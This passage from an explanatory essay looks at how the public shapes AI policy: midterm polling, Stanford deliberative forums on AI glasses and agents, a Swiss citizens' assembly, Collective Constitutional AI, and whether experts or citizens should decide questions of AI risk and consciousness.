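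These results, and the California poll that an opponent helped to write, suggest that support for regulation doesn't depend on one-sided questions. But they don't show that people care much about regulation. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and politicians can ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue.

The midterm elections of November 2026 tested this. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but the issues were job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and those funded by the industry did poorly. But Democrats won by wide margins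 across the country, so the groups' records may depend on which candidates they happened to support.

The new Congress therefore has little basis for claiming that voters elected it to prevent extinction. It has a better claim to act on the harms that candidates talked about. Independent testing could also address some of those harms, such as chatbots' harm to children, and this may give testing a firmer democratic basis than fear of extinction does.

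### What people concluded after deliberating

Deliberative exercises are meant to find out what people would think if they had time and information. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part, so researchers can tell whether opinions changed because of the discussions or because of something in the news.

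Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run several of these forums on AI with Meta. A 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). A 2024 forum on AI agents had nearly 900 participants in five more countries (Stanford CDDRL, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

The most detailed figures come from a November 2025 forum where 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. The table shows how their opinions changed (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

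| Proposal, November 2025 | Support, before and after | Oppose, before and after | Don't know, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always be processing and decide what to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| The user should control when the glasses process and record | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools should set rules for their own settings | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |
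| There should be no rules on use in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → under 1% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% | 11% → 3% |

Deliberation mostly strengthened opinions that were already in the majority. Opposition to glasses that automatically decide what to record rose by 18 points. On balance, about 9 of those points came from people who had answered "don't know", 6 from people in the middle and only 2 from supporters. So many people had no firm view before deliberating, but the majority was already on the side that gained support. If the same were true of safety testing, the majorities in ordinary polls would be a reasonable guide to what people would want after thinking about it.

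Participants turned against having no rules in public, but government rules still had less than 40% support, and their average rating did not change significantly. They doubted the government's motives and competence, but trusted people to follow social norms in public, and employers and schools to make rules for their own buildings.

The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47% during the forum. It had risen in the earlier forums too, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Perhaps people's fears decline as they learn more. But Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised the forum, and a control group can't correct for briefing materials that make a product look good. An advisory committee vetted the materials, which reduces that risk. An AI-assisted platform moderated the small groups, and 57% of participants had used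 a chatbot to learn about the briefing materials beforehand, so some may also have become more positive about AI because it had just been useful to them.

Another forum that month involved 503 people in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Microsoft and PayPal among the companies taking part. It reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it, and a yes-or-no poll question can't record that kind of conditional answer.

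Deliberative polls can also examine legislation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. For the Colorado group, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. A group that small can reveal people's reasons, but it can't show which side has the majority in a closely divided state.

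Citizens' assemblies go further than deliberative polls because their members write the recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people met for four days in November 2025. They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, better labelling of human work, and support for people who have to change careers. They also urged people to avoid humanising AI and wanted to limit its power to make decisions alone. They could agree on this without settling whether AI might be conscious, although a welfare advocate might think the advice against humanising AI assumed an answer.

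The Swiss assembly did not measure how its members' opinions changed, and its members were unusually willing to take part. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who filled in the survey, 177 were available for all four days, about 2.5% of those invited. The organisers drew the 40 members from this group, using weights that brought them closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. Weighting can't correct for an interest in AI that most people don't share. The host was a university AI centre, and one of the proposals was long-term funding for research.

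AI companies sometimes train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let the public shape one directly. In 2023, they had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions, then turned the suggestions that did well into a constitution and trained a model on it (*C3AI*, 2025). Roughly half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in the one that the AI company Anthropic had written itself. The public's model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and was about as capable.

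*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring statements that had support across groups with different opinions. That protects minorities from principles they reject, but it also tends to remove the most contested questions, so selecting for agreement is a poor way to decide whether an AI can be wronged.

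Whether people change their minds for good reasons also matters. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinions shifted afterwards, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. New arguments did not have the same effect. The stronger link for well-justified views is encouraging, but people may also have been following the mood of the group.

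None of these exercises asked people to decide about extinction or machine consciousness. Choosing settings for a pair of glasses is much easier than choosing between a ban on powerful AI and the benefits it might bring. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says there is growing evidence from more than 1,000 such processes worldwide that they reduce polarisation and build trust, but acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. Companies may release a new generation of AI models before an assembly has heard the evidence about the previous one.

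### Experts and uninformed majorities

Some experts will object that safety policy is too technical for the public to decide, however long people deliberate. Democracies already accept a version of this argument, and few people think a country should set interest rates by referendum. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* cites Scharpf's point that every advanced democracy delegates some decisions to bodies that voters don't control directly, such as constitutional courts, central banks and technical agencies.

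Delegation is easier to justify when elected politicians set the goal and experts work out how to reach it. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but they have no special authority over how much risk the people living below it should bear. Similarly, testers might estimate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster. The decision to accept that chance for the sake of better medicines belongs to everyone who would share the risk.

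This division of labour works less well for extinction risk, because experts disagree about it so widely that whoever chooses the experts may in effect choose the policy. A legislature could require regulators to consult experts who disagree, publish the range of their estimates, and explain why they relied on some more than others. Citizens who disagreed with the decision could then at least see how the regulators reached it and challenge them on it, which is what Schmidt means by accountability and transparency.

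Expertise helps even less with consciousness. A neuroscientist can explain what a theory predicts about a machine, but nobody has a test that would show which theory is right. What to do while we don't know is partly a moral question, and a citizens' assembly could consider it just as well as a panel of engineers. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that a general commitment to deliberation isn't enough, and that supporters should examine which questions assemblies are suited to. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that Britain make such an assembly permanent. A permanent body could reconsider how AI should be treated when evidence or opinion changed.
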